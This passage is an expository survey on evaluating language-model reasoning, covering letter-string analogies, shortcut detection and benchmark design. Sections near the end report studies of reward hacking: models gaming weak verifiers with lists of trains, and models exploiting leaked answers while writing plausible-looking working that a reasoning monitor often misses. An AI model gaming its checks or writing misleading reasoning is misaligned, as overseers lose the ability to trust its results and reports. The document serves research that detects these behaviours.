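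Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did worse on the unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 could still read the new alphabets. It correctly named the next letter at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time.

Lewis and Mitchell also examined a sample of wrong answers. Both GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes followed the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, a mistake that very few people made. A preference for the familiar order would produce such errors. Lewis and Mitchell didn't report how common they were, so we don't know how much of the fall in scores they explain.

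Some answers marked wrong are reasonable. If f g h i becomes f g h j, the expected answer for e f g h is e f g i, but "replace the last letter with j" also fits the example and gives e f g j. Alternative rules like this accounted for 39% of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

### Whether the difficulty was counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a shuffled alphabet makes the problems harder for a reason unrelated to analogy. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position by counting along a list, and language models were known to count badly.

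In the alphabet that Hodel and West used, for example, b f z t are letters 6 to 9. If b f z t becomes b f z n, the last letter moves from position 9 to position 10. The same change turns p d i c, letters 21 to 24, into p d i s.

To test this explanation, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. They didn't mention positions or tell it to use code, but it usually wrote a short program to find each letter's position. It solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two, performing about as well as the people who took the same test. Results were nearly identical with a second shuffled alphabet, which they created for this test.

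Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) published an expanded version under the same title. Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems. The version that could use code solved 22.5% when they told it not to, so the improvement came from the code. Written reasoning alone helped somewhat but left GPT-4 well below the human average. When they asked it how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances of up to two places, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

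One detail in the first version supports the counting explanation particularly well. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems in which it had to extend a sequence with a step of two. It solved the one problem where it used code to measure the step, and in the other nine it wrongly treated the step as one.

The test was small, though, and code helped more with some kinds of problem than others. GPT-4 solved only 6 of the 20 sorting problems and none of the 20 that required it to correct a letter, although 16 of its answers to the letter problems followed a valid alternative rule.

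This experiment is good evidence that GPT-4's low score didn't come from a general inability to find a rule and apply it elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about how GPT-3 solved the original problems. GPT-3 could use an alphabet it already knew, and we can't determine how much it relied on that from a later model's success with a different tool.

### The rejoinder

In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) argued that the problems do not require using the letters' positions. A solver only has to see that n comes right after t and then find the letter right after c. They added that Douglas Hofstadter and Mitchell, who invented these puzzles, had meant them to exclude arithmetic. They also pointed out that the code had turned an unfamiliar sequence of letters into a familiar sequence of numbers.

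Webb and colleagues replied in their 2025 version that people also solve new problems by converting them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 had itself chosen the conversion.

The measurements on the two sides are compatible. GPT-4 could name the letter after a given one, as Lewis and Mitchell found, but it couldn't reliably measure the distance between two letters, as Webb and colleagues found. Solving the puzzle takes something like both abilities, since the solver has to notice how t and n are related before applying that relation to c. (The comparison is loose, because the two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets.)

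The remaining disagreement is over what the test should measure, and more scores of the same kind won't settle it. GPT-4's low scores count against its analogical reasoning if noticing that n follows t is part of that reasoning, but not if it is a separate skill that the reasoning relies on.

The longer study also found that people did only slightly better than GPT-3 on problems that combined a change with one further complication, such as a reversed sequence. People averaged 36% and GPT-3 averaged 33%.

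### Newer models on the shuffled alphabet

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the problems from the reply by Webb and colleagues to five recent models, with 600 problems for each step size:

| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
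| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Webb and colleagues' human participants averaged 51.5% on problems with a step of two, and every model except GLM-5.3 scored higher. Whatever held GPT-4 back in 2024 was not a permanent limit of language models. But GPT-5.4 could have improved because it counts better, finds rules better, or both, so its scores don't show who was right about GPT-4.

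These results don't show that the familiar alphabet has stopped mattering either. Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so we can't tell whether shuffling lowered the weaker models' scores. They also used only one shuffled alphabet, and these problems have been public since at least 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

The lowest scores also need careful interpretation. With a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of the letter-correction problems right, but Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer. A model that followed a valid alternative rule, as GPT-4 often had on these problems, would be marked wrong.

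### Competence and performance

The dispute over counting depends on the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts it to language models. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic.

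Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are much more willing to question a model's successes than its failures, and they describe three ways in which a capable model can fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise states that neither one success nor one failure shows whether a model has a capacity.

A task may require an additional skill. They give counting in the letter-string problems as an example and observe that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take. This is easier for people than for models because people can look at the alphabet as they count.

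A model that has to answer at once may also fail on a problem that it would solve with written reasoning. A lower score after relabelling may therefore apply only to the effort setting tested.

The most important possibility for order bias is interference, in which a model has a general method but a cruder one sometimes overrides it. Suppose a model solves every ordered chain by following the edges, and so scores 100% without using alphabetical order. When the letters are jumbled, it habitually writes the next letter of the alphabet instead of following the edges in three chains out of ten. Its score falls to 70%, and every error follows alphabetical order. The model has an order bias, but the argument from relabelling still reaches a false conclusion, because none of the original score came from label order.

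Errors that follow the alphabet therefore show that the familiar order affects a model's answers, but not that the model needed it to answer correctly before. Names with no familiar order, such as invented words, would help distinguish the two cases. The model whose errors came from interference would return to 100%, as long as the new words were easy to read, while a model that had only been following the alphabet would still fail.

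With so many possible excuses, a defender could explain away any failure, so each excuse should be backed by evidence. Webb and colleagues tested the counting explanation by removing the need to count and measuring whether the score recovered. If the score had stayed at 22%, that explanation would have become doubtful.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a different way to separate competence from performance. It treats the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works well for grammar, where a tester can compare the probabilities of a correct sentence and an incorrect one. It would be less useful here, because a preference for familiar sequences is part of those probabilities and would therefore count as competence.

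A company that needs correct routes through a network with arbitrary names should care about a lower score after relabelling, whatever caused it. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned to search a graph needs to know why the score fell.

### People and familiar content

People reason better about familiar things too. Suppose that every student reads and that some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might not include any students. People often accept this argument anyway, because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays".

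*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several language models on three kinds of problem, including arguments like these. Each problem came in versions whose content supported the logical answer, conflicted with it, or consisted of nonsense words. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the content supported the logic. On a much easier task, comparing the sizes of two things, nearly everyone did well and content had no significant effect on accuracy.

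The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked to choose the cards that could prove the rule false. Most choose D and 3, but the right answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule and nothing on the back of the 3 could. When the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract problems right.

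A lower score on unfamiliar content shows that familiar content contributes to the score, for both people and models. It does not show that a person lacks general reasoning ability, since in these results mathematicians also do worse on unfamiliar content. Nobody has shown that this conclusion is any safer to draw about models.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that relying on familiar content may even be useful, since most of what people hear and models read is believable. They consider whether models copied human mistakes from their training text or developed the same tendency independently because it helps them predict text. In either case, the fact that people make similar mistakes doesn't make a benchmark score more accurate. If ordered labels raise a model's score, that score overestimates how well the model does on problems without them.

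A comparison with people can show that a test is fair enough to pass, but it can't establish how a model passes or fails. People aren't equally sensitive to every kind of familiarity, since they did about equally well with any alphabet in Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string experiments. Similar scores also don't imply similar causes. Song and colleagues trace some order biases in models to the left-to-right design of transformers, which is independent of the training data. Hodel and West point out that adults would probably outperform children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy.

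### Why a high score after relabelling isn't proof either

Relabelling removes cues that depend on names but leaves others, such as how often the prompt mentions a node. In the formula a + (1 − a)c, c is now the success rate of any shortcuts that still work. A model that scores 90% on relabelled problems might solve 90% of them and have no shortcut left, or it might solve half and use a shortcut that is right 80% of the time on the rest, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

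Lewis and Mitchell's longer study contains a good example. They tested GPT-4 on digit matrices, puzzles that Webb and colleagues had designed for their original study. Each is a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell missing, and the solver has to work out the pattern and fill the gap. Lewis and Mitchell changed the puzzles in two ways, replacing the digits with symbols in one version and moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner in the other:

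| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Empty cell anywhere in the grid | 77.1% | 47.7% |

Changing the symbols barely affected GPT-4's score, so a researcher who had tried only relabelling might have concluded that its method was general. Moving the gap lowered the score by 33 points, although GPT-4 could find the gap in its new position and people had no trouble with the change. Perhaps GPT-4 had learned to continue a pattern at the end of a text and couldn't use that method when the missing piece came earlier. Or perhaps it used a general method that was harder to apply when some of the evidence came after the gap. The scores fit both explanations, as they did for relabelling.

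The symbol version also left out the puzzles in which digits go up or down in steps, because symbols have no natural order. The familiar order of digits could have helped most in those puzzles, so the steady score doesn't show that GPT-4 could do without it.

A model can also undo the relabelling. If it can write enough before answering, it could rename the nodes A, B, C in the order they appear in the prompt and then look for a path in alphabetical order. If the prompt happens to list the nodes in the order of the correct path, the old shortcut works again.

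However, an unusual method isn't necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a model's method because people wouldn't use it. They compare a network that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general way to add that differs from ours. Only the first network fails on new numbers. By that standard, GPT-4's programs for looking up letters were a legitimate part of a solution, because the same lookup works for any alphabet.

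## Tests that detect shortcuts

Relabelling exposes only shortcuts that depend on names, so researchers also use other tests. Those that take the least work can be run before any language model has seen the problems. Others need a model's answers, and a few need its written reasoning or its internal numbers.

### Simple rules and missing premises

A designer can start by running a rule that ignores a problem's structure, such as "list the labels in alphabetical order", on every item. The rule should do no better than guessing. Suppose a test has 400 yes/no questions about whether two nodes are connected, and the answer to half of them is "yes". Suppose also that a rule that answers "yes" when both nodes appear often in the prompt gets 58% right. The test statistic that Gardner and colleagues used for single words gives z = (0.58 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 400) = 3.2, so this score is unlikely to be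 luck.

This check finds only rules that someone thinks to try. A small trained classifier can search more widely. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes one for SNLI, an inference dataset in which each item has a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier was given only the hypothesis, as a collection of words and word pairs, and still predicted the answers well.

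It could do so because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits in how they wrote them. For example, given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the writer produced a contradiction by adding "not" (she is not taking money for them) and a neutral statement by adding a purpose (she is selling them to help provide for her family).

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that an inference test should at least require both the premise and the hypothesis. SNLI questions can often be answered without the premise. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a small language model scored 88.3% on SNLI after training on both parts and 69.4% after training on hypotheses alone. Guessing would give about 33%.

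*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same problem in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may share many of the same biases.

In a graph problem, the equivalent test is to delete the edges and still ask for the path. A model that simply lists the nodes from A to J would still be right on every chain labeled in that order. The test can miss a shortcut, though, if the designer deletes the part that contains it. Jiang and Zhai's faulty generator listed people's names in the order of the line, so the list and the question together revealed the answer. A classifier given only the question would not have detected this, because the names were random.

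As with simple rules, a high score on partial input shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a model takes it.

### Answer options without the question

The options in a multiple-choice test can also reveal the answer. In RAVEN, a set of computer-generated visual puzzles, each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with a gap and offers eight ways to fill it. The generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can find the right answer by combining the most common values, without looking at the grid.

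*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the questions, using 1,000 items from each of three tests. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC science items right, where guessing would give about 25%.

Balepur and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are worthless. They read 180 pieces of written reasoning by three of the models and found some plainly shallow methods, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Reconstructing a science question takes some knowledge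 of science, which is what the test measures.

This evidence depends on the written reasoning fairly describing how the models chose their answers. The reasoning passed three checks, including one in which the models mentioned cues the researchers had planted in the options. Balepur and colleagues treat it as informative but not conclusive. They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

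Test designers can find questions that need repair by reading a model's reasoning. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. After Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which is wrong.

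### Telling a model not to reason

Another check gives the model the complete problem but asks it not to use the ability being tested. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to try to answer correctly "without performing any logical reasoning" on two established logic tests and on their own test, *DivLogicEval*. Their test fills logical formulas with unrelated everyday sentences so that general knowledge doesn't help.

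| Test | Normal prompt | Told not to reason logically |
|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| LogiQA2 | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| DivLogicEval | 32.2% | 28.6% |

Scores on the established tests went up, and Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that those tests depend less on logic than theirs does. But the changes are small, and with about 1,000 questions per test, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. Chung and colleagues also used a stricter score, which requires the right answer in all four rotations of the options. On that score, LogiQA2 results rose from 15.9% to 20.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

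Chung and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction can't turn off a model's ability to reason. GPT-3.5 may have reasoned just as much in both conditions, or its reasoning may have been so poor that skipping it did no harm. The result is a reason to examine ReClor and LogiQA2 more closely, but it doesn't identify a shortcut.

### Checking that equivalent problems get the same answer

Relabelling a graph is an example of metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. Programmers use it when they don't know the correct output but know how two outputs should be related. For example, in a graph whose edges run both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program gives different lengths, it has a bug, even if nobody knows the correct length.

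*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to logic problems. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the model answers "true", "false" or "unknown". A program stores the problem as logical formulas and changes them using one of 20 rules that preserve the answer. A language model then turns the changed formulas back into English, and the model under test answers both versions.

Their example has the premises that all social media applications have chat or video features and that TikTok is one of these applications. The conclusion is that TikTok has chat or video features. The rules fall into four groups, and the last column shows how often six models gave different answers to the two versions:

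| What changes | Example | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
| Symbols | Replace "social media application" with "property P" | 33.1% |
| Logical form | Replace "if it is one, it has chat" with "either it isn't one or it has chat" | 24.8% |
| Premises | Reorder, repeat, merge or split premises, or add an irrelevant one | 16.3% |

Across all 3,091 pairs, the rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely on a problem's wording as well as its logical structure.

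The figure for symbols should be read with care because some of these changes only rename an object, while others replace a meaningful phrase with an abstract letter. In one case, a model correctly answered a question about a text summarisation program but switched to "unknown" when letters replaced the phrases. It may have been using its knowledge of such programs as a shortcut, or found the abstract version harder to follow, as people do with the abstract card problem.

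Some of the disagreement may also be random. Zhou and colleagues turned off random sampling except in the two reasoning models, where they couldn't, and they don't report how often answers to identical prompts disagreed. In Jiang and Zhai's repeat test, some answers to identical prompts differed.

### Where agreement misleads

As in Jiang and Zhai's tests, some of the agreement is on wrong answers. For GPT-5.2, prompted to reason step by step, the pairs divide as follows:

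- right on both versions: 56.8%
- different answers: 26.8%
- the same wrong answer on both: 16.4%

The pairs agreed 73.2% of the time, but more than a fifth of that agreement was on wrong answers, which a tester can detect only with an answer key.

The disagreement rate can be misleading because it can rise even when a model gets more pairs right. When Zhou and colleagues added an instruction to reason step by step, DeepSeek Reasoner's disagreement rate rose from 20.7% to 29.4%, but the share of pairs it got right on both versions also rose, from 49.9% to 56.7%. Its disagreement rate had been lower without the instruction partly because it gave the same wrong answer twice on 29.4% of pairs, compared with 13.9% with the instruction.

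The new version of a problem can also be faulty. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check whether the English matched the formulas in a sample of 360 disagreements. It flagged 54, and people confirmed that the meaning had changed in four. Including one answer that the software had misread, the false alarm rate was 1.4% (5 of 360). The true rate could be higher, because people checked only the cases that GPT-5.4 flagged.

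The error rate can be much higher when a language model does the rewording without formulas. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) flag a rewording of a mathematical statement if most models fail it after getting the original right. Using this method, they found that 4 of the 129 groups in MathCheck, a published test, contained a rewording with a different meaning. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. In one category of their own rewordings, 7 of the 15 they audited were wrong.

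In a study of order bias, this audit may flag a valid relabelled problem as faulty if every model fails it because they all prefer alphabetical order. For a graph test, it is better to check the answer by rerunning the search program on the relabelled graph.

A second paper also named *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) describes software that lets users write their own rules for changing logic problems. Before accepting a rule, the software tries it on five sample problems and uses the theorem prover Z3 to confirm that the logic stays the same. This can catch careless mistakes, but it can't prove that a rule preserves the logic of every problem.

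### Statistics for pairs

Since both versions of a problem have the same structure, a tester should compare them problem by problem. Suppose a model attempts 100 graph problems with ordered names and the same 100 with shuffled names:

| | Shuffled version right | Shuffled version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered version right | 60 | 15 |
| Ordered version wrong | 5 | 20 |

The model scores 75% with ordered names and 65% with shuffled ones. If the two sets of problems were unrelated, the difference would be about 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence.

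McNemar's test ignores the 80 problems on which the model was right twice or wrong twice, because they say nothing about which version is easier. It asks whether the other 20 split more unevenly than chance would explain. With b problems right only in the ordered version and c right only in the shuffled one, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 5)² / (15 + 5) = 5.

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the names made no difference. Calculating the probability exactly is safer with so few problems. Twenty coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time, so the conclusion is the same.

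A much less stable model can get the same two scores. If b is 35 and c is 25, the scores are again 75% and 65%, but χ² is only 1.7. The names may have made no overall difference to this model, even though its answers changed between right and wrong on 60 of the 100 problems. If b and c are equal, χ² is zero however many answers change. A tester therefore needs to report the number of changes as well as the test result.

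When each problem has three or more versions, Thomas and Thomas recommend Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test. It tests whether a model is equally accurate on all the versions.

Requiring a right answer on every version also lowers scores, which can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Thomas and Thomas used about six rewordings per statement. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate, so if its mistakes were random, it would get all six right only 40% of the time (0.86⁶). DeepSeek V3, at 96.4%, would do so 80% of the time. The actual figures were 50% and 82%, so most of the gap between the two models comes from their difference in accuracy.

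To separate the two, Thomas and Thomas also looked only at statements that a model had judged correctly in their original wording. Of the 43 that every model got right, at least one rewording changed Claude Haiku's answer on 18 and DeepSeek V3's on two.

That is a fairer comparison, but some of the original right answers may have been lucky. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses the rest. It gets 80 right the first time, 20 of them by luck. If it guesses afresh after each rewording, about 10 of the 80 answers will change on any one rewording, and nearly all 20 lucky ones will change on at least one of six. If the guesses are random, repeating the original prompt can help measure this effect. Also, every statement in this test was true, so a model that always answered "true" would have looked perfectly consistent.

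### Putting the cue on the wrong path

In a graph problem, a designer can create a cue-conflict item by giving a dead end the next letter of the alphabet. Suppose a path has reached B, which has two edges onwards. One leads to the target and the other to a dead end. The designer can name these two nodes in three ways:

| Version | Node on the correct path | Dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Cue helps | C | K |
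| No cue | F | K |
| Cue misleads | K | C |

The graph is the same each time and every name is a single letter, so the versions should be about equally easy to read. If a model scores 80%, 70% and 55%, familiar order seems to have raised its score by 10 points when it favored the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it favored a wrong one.

The wrong answers provide another check. A model will sometimes enter the dead end for unrelated reasons, so the tester should compare how often it does so under each name. If it enters the dead end in 12% of problems when the node is called K and in 27% when it is called C, the name probably accounts for the extra 15 points. As with the earlier jumbled chains, a bias in the misleading version doesn't prove that the model needed the cue in the helpful one. Comparing the "cue helps" and "no cue" versions tests whether the original score depended on the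 cue.

Such items test only one suspected shortcut at a time. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) assembled tests for six kinds of shortcut in language tasks. It found that models were often overconfident on datasets with shortcuts, so a tester can't rely on a model's confidence to tell whether it is using one.

### Changing the check instead of the prompt

In all the methods based on pairs, the new prompt may be harder than the original, as described in the previous section. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, avoid this problem by keeping the prompt unchanged. The model answers once, and they check that answer in two ways. They call the method isomorphic perturbation testing because the second check uses a relabelled copy of the problem with the same structure.

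Each problem describes some trains, and the model must give a rule that explains which ones go east. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model could also answer "train0 goes east and train1 goes west", which isn't a rule.

A verifier that checks only whether the answer assigns each train the right direction will accept both a rule about red cars and a list of trains. Helff and colleagues therefore check the answer again after renaming the trains and cars, for example from train0 to t1, while keeping the colours. The rule still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists.

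They gave each model 1,000 of these problems. An answer that passed the ordinary check and failed the renamed one counted as a shortcut. For GPT-5-mini, the number depended on the effort setting:

| Effort | Shortcuts | Hardest problems solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8% |
| Medium | 32 | 23% |
| High | 84 | 44% |

(A breakdown by difficulty gives 83 for high effort.) The extra effort produced more real solutions and more shortcuts. On the 250 hardest problems, GPT-5-mini found about 20 real rules at low effort and 110 at high effort, along with 59 shortcuts.

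Some of the shortcuts were simple lists, while others looked like rules. GPT-5, for example, once answered that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, which it named individually. Someone skimming the answers could easily mistake this for a real rule.

Helff and colleagues link shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They found none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or three Ministral models, which they class as trained without it, although they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. This training doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Two of the three Olmo models that had it also took none, and GPT-5 took only four.

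A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on these problems for about 500 steps, rewarding one according to the ordinary check and the other according to the renamed check. For the copy trained with the ordinary check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the two scores stayed together throughout.

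The copies differed only in the check, so the weaker check must have encouraged the shortcut, at least for this model and this kind of problem. The experiment had just one run of each kind.

This method works only when the answer is something general, such as a rule or a program. It can't detect a model that solves an alphabetically labelled chain by listing the letters in order. If the model answers A–B–C–D and the checker renames the nodes in both the graph and the answer, the path is still correct, however the model found it. A tester could instead ask the model to write a program that finds paths, then run that program on relabelled graphs.

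Renaming also leaves other coincidences in place. Suppose the real rule is that trains with a short car go east, but all the short cars in the example happen to be red. The rule that trains with a red car go east will then pass both checks, though trying it on new trains would expose the mistake.

### Planting a known cue

Designers can also deliberately put a cue into a test. Because they control the cue, they can remove it completely and measure how much the score changes.

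*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for shortcuts in AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Developers often improve a harness by trying changes and keeping those that raise a benchmark score, which can build a shortcut into the harness.

Their test, Syn-Ledger, has 320 arithmetic problems about accounts. Each comes with 12 documents, and only two of them contain the figures the agent needs. Zhu and colleagues varied five features of the documents:

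- the style of the file name
- how deep the file is in the folders
- its rank in search results
- where the relevant records are in the document
- the format of the records

Each feature has a favourable form, such as a short file name. Seven-eighths of the needed documents have it, compared with half of the others. A typical problem therefore has 1.75 needed and 5 unneeded documents with the favourable form of a given feature. Choosing one of these at random finds a needed document 26% of the time (1.75 / 6.75), compared with about 5% (0.25 / 5.25) when choosing among the rest. In the neutral version, no feature or combination of features helps identify the needed documents.

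The initial harness scored 81.9% with the cues and 15.2% without them. Some of the drop probably came from the agent running out of chances to open files, because search rank and record position also affect how much work it takes to reach a figure. An agent could open files only six times per problem, and each time it saw three of the six records in a document. When the relevant records moved to the second half of a document, the agent had to open that document twice.

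Comparing changes in the harness partly deals with this, since the same limits apply to every harness. Zhu and colleagues tested HarnessEvolve, an existing method for improving a harness, on 208 problems that the method hadn't used. It raised the score over the initial version by 11.7 points with the cues, but by only 3.0 points without them. New problems alone couldn't expose this dependence on the cues, because they contained the cues too.

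Zhu and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to judge whether the difference was due to chance. They averaged the three attempts at each problem, drew problems at random with replacement, and recalculated every score from the same draw. Over 20,000 draws, the middle 95% of estimates of the lost advantage ranged from 2.4 to 14.9 points. This method also suits a graph test with several questions about each graph, as long as the tester draws whole graphs instead of single questions.

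Zhu and colleagues also created five changes that shouldn't matter, such as different line endings and extra spaces, but used them only to check that the test was built correctly. A benchmark designer could also test models on these changes. If extra spaces lower a score as much as relabelling does, the drop after relabelling isn't good evidence of a preference for particular names.

Planting a cue in a test shows what a system does when that cue is available, but not whether the system found some other cue in an existing benchmark. To test for that, Zhu and colleagues had a second AI agent look for changes to a test's presentation that would erase a harness's gains. A program rejected any change that altered the problems or their answers. On a set of questions about US Treasury documents, the agent changed the format of the search results, and an 8.2-point gain became a 5.1-point loss.

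### Measuring how early the answer is available

A tester who can see and edit a model's written reasoning can cut it short. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to find models that get their answers from a loophole and then write plausible solutions to fit those answers.

Researchers trained models to use shortcuts by giving them mathematics problems with a flaw. In one version, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, where it looked like a question number. One prompt began with "24.", the correct answer, and then asked how many irregular triangles could be formed from the corners of a cube. A trained model wrote out some working, reached a different number, and then "corrected" itself to 24. In another version, the verifier accepted any negative number, and models learned to solve the problem normally and add a minus sign.

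The test, called TRACE, stops the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. At each point, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers and calculated the share that earned the reward. Here are two invented examples:

| Share of the reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the loophole | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
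| Model that solves the problem | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

TRACE's score is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average. A high score means the model could have earned its reward without most of what it wrote. Wang and colleagues flagged an answer if its score was above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

The researchers compared TRACE with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that used the loophole with the share of loophole answers that were flagged. A perfect score is 1. For one small model trained on mathematics problems with the answer in the prompt, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. In a similar test with programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

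Wang and colleagues decided which answers had used the loophole by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model failed. A problem with a wrong hint is a cue-conflict item, so they were judging TRACE against a simpler test that needs no access to the reasoning. TRACE is more useful when nobody knows what the loophole is. In one experiment, about a quarter of the training problems contained the answer. Wang and colleagues sorted a model's responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. It correctly identified the question number. When they grouped the responses by the reader's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the loophole.

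TRACE can mistake an easy problem for a loophole. Models sometimes keep writing long after they have found the answer, which raises the score even when the method is sound. TRACE also works poorly when a model can guess from a few possible answers, as in multiple-choice questions and some logic puzzles. If the model was already using the loophole before training, the threshold will be too high.

Running TRACE on the same graph twice, once with ordered names and once with shuffled names, would reduce the first of these problems for label order. If the model can give the path almost immediately with ordered names but needs most of its reasoning with shuffled ones, it is probably getting the answer from the names. This comparison isn't possible with models whose developers hide the reasoning.

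### Looking inside the model and its training text

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can train a probe, a simple classifier like the one Jiang and Zhai used to recover right answers. To look for a shortcut, they could use a probe to test whether the model represents the next letter of the alphabet while it chooses a node. But finding this information wouldn't show that the model uses it.

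Ablation disables a component to test whether the model uses it. For label order, the successor heads discussed earlier are the obvious components to try. A tester should measure accuracy as well as consistency, because Jiang and Zhai found that a model can become more consistent just by getting both versions wrong more often.

Researchers with access to the training text can also count how often a sequence occurs, but a match between these counts and a model's errors is only a correlation. Data attribution is meant to give better evidence of the cause by estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. Researchers can check an estimate directly by retraining the model without those examples, but this is usually too expensive for a large model. A preference for alphabetical order is also hard to trace because it could come from millions of ordinary lists that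 each contribute very little.

### A protocol for a new benchmark

Someone building a graph or logic benchmark can do most of this without access to a model's internals:

1. Assign names at random, and shuffle the facts separately from the names. Do the same for any other detail that the generator would otherwise fix, such as which node comes first in an edge or where the right option appears.
2. Run simple rules on the finished problems, including the most common answer, alphabetical order, the latest-named neighbour and the number of times each node is mentioned. Then train a small classifier on features like these. If anything beats guessing, change the generator.
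3. Delete the edges or premises and give what is left to a strong model. Read its reasoning when it succeeds.
4. Make several versions of each problem: ordered names, shuffled names, and names that point to a wrong answer. Use the same set of letters in each. Have a program solve every version again to confirm the answer.
5. Include an exact repeat of some prompts and a change that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces. These show how much a score varies when the names stay the same.
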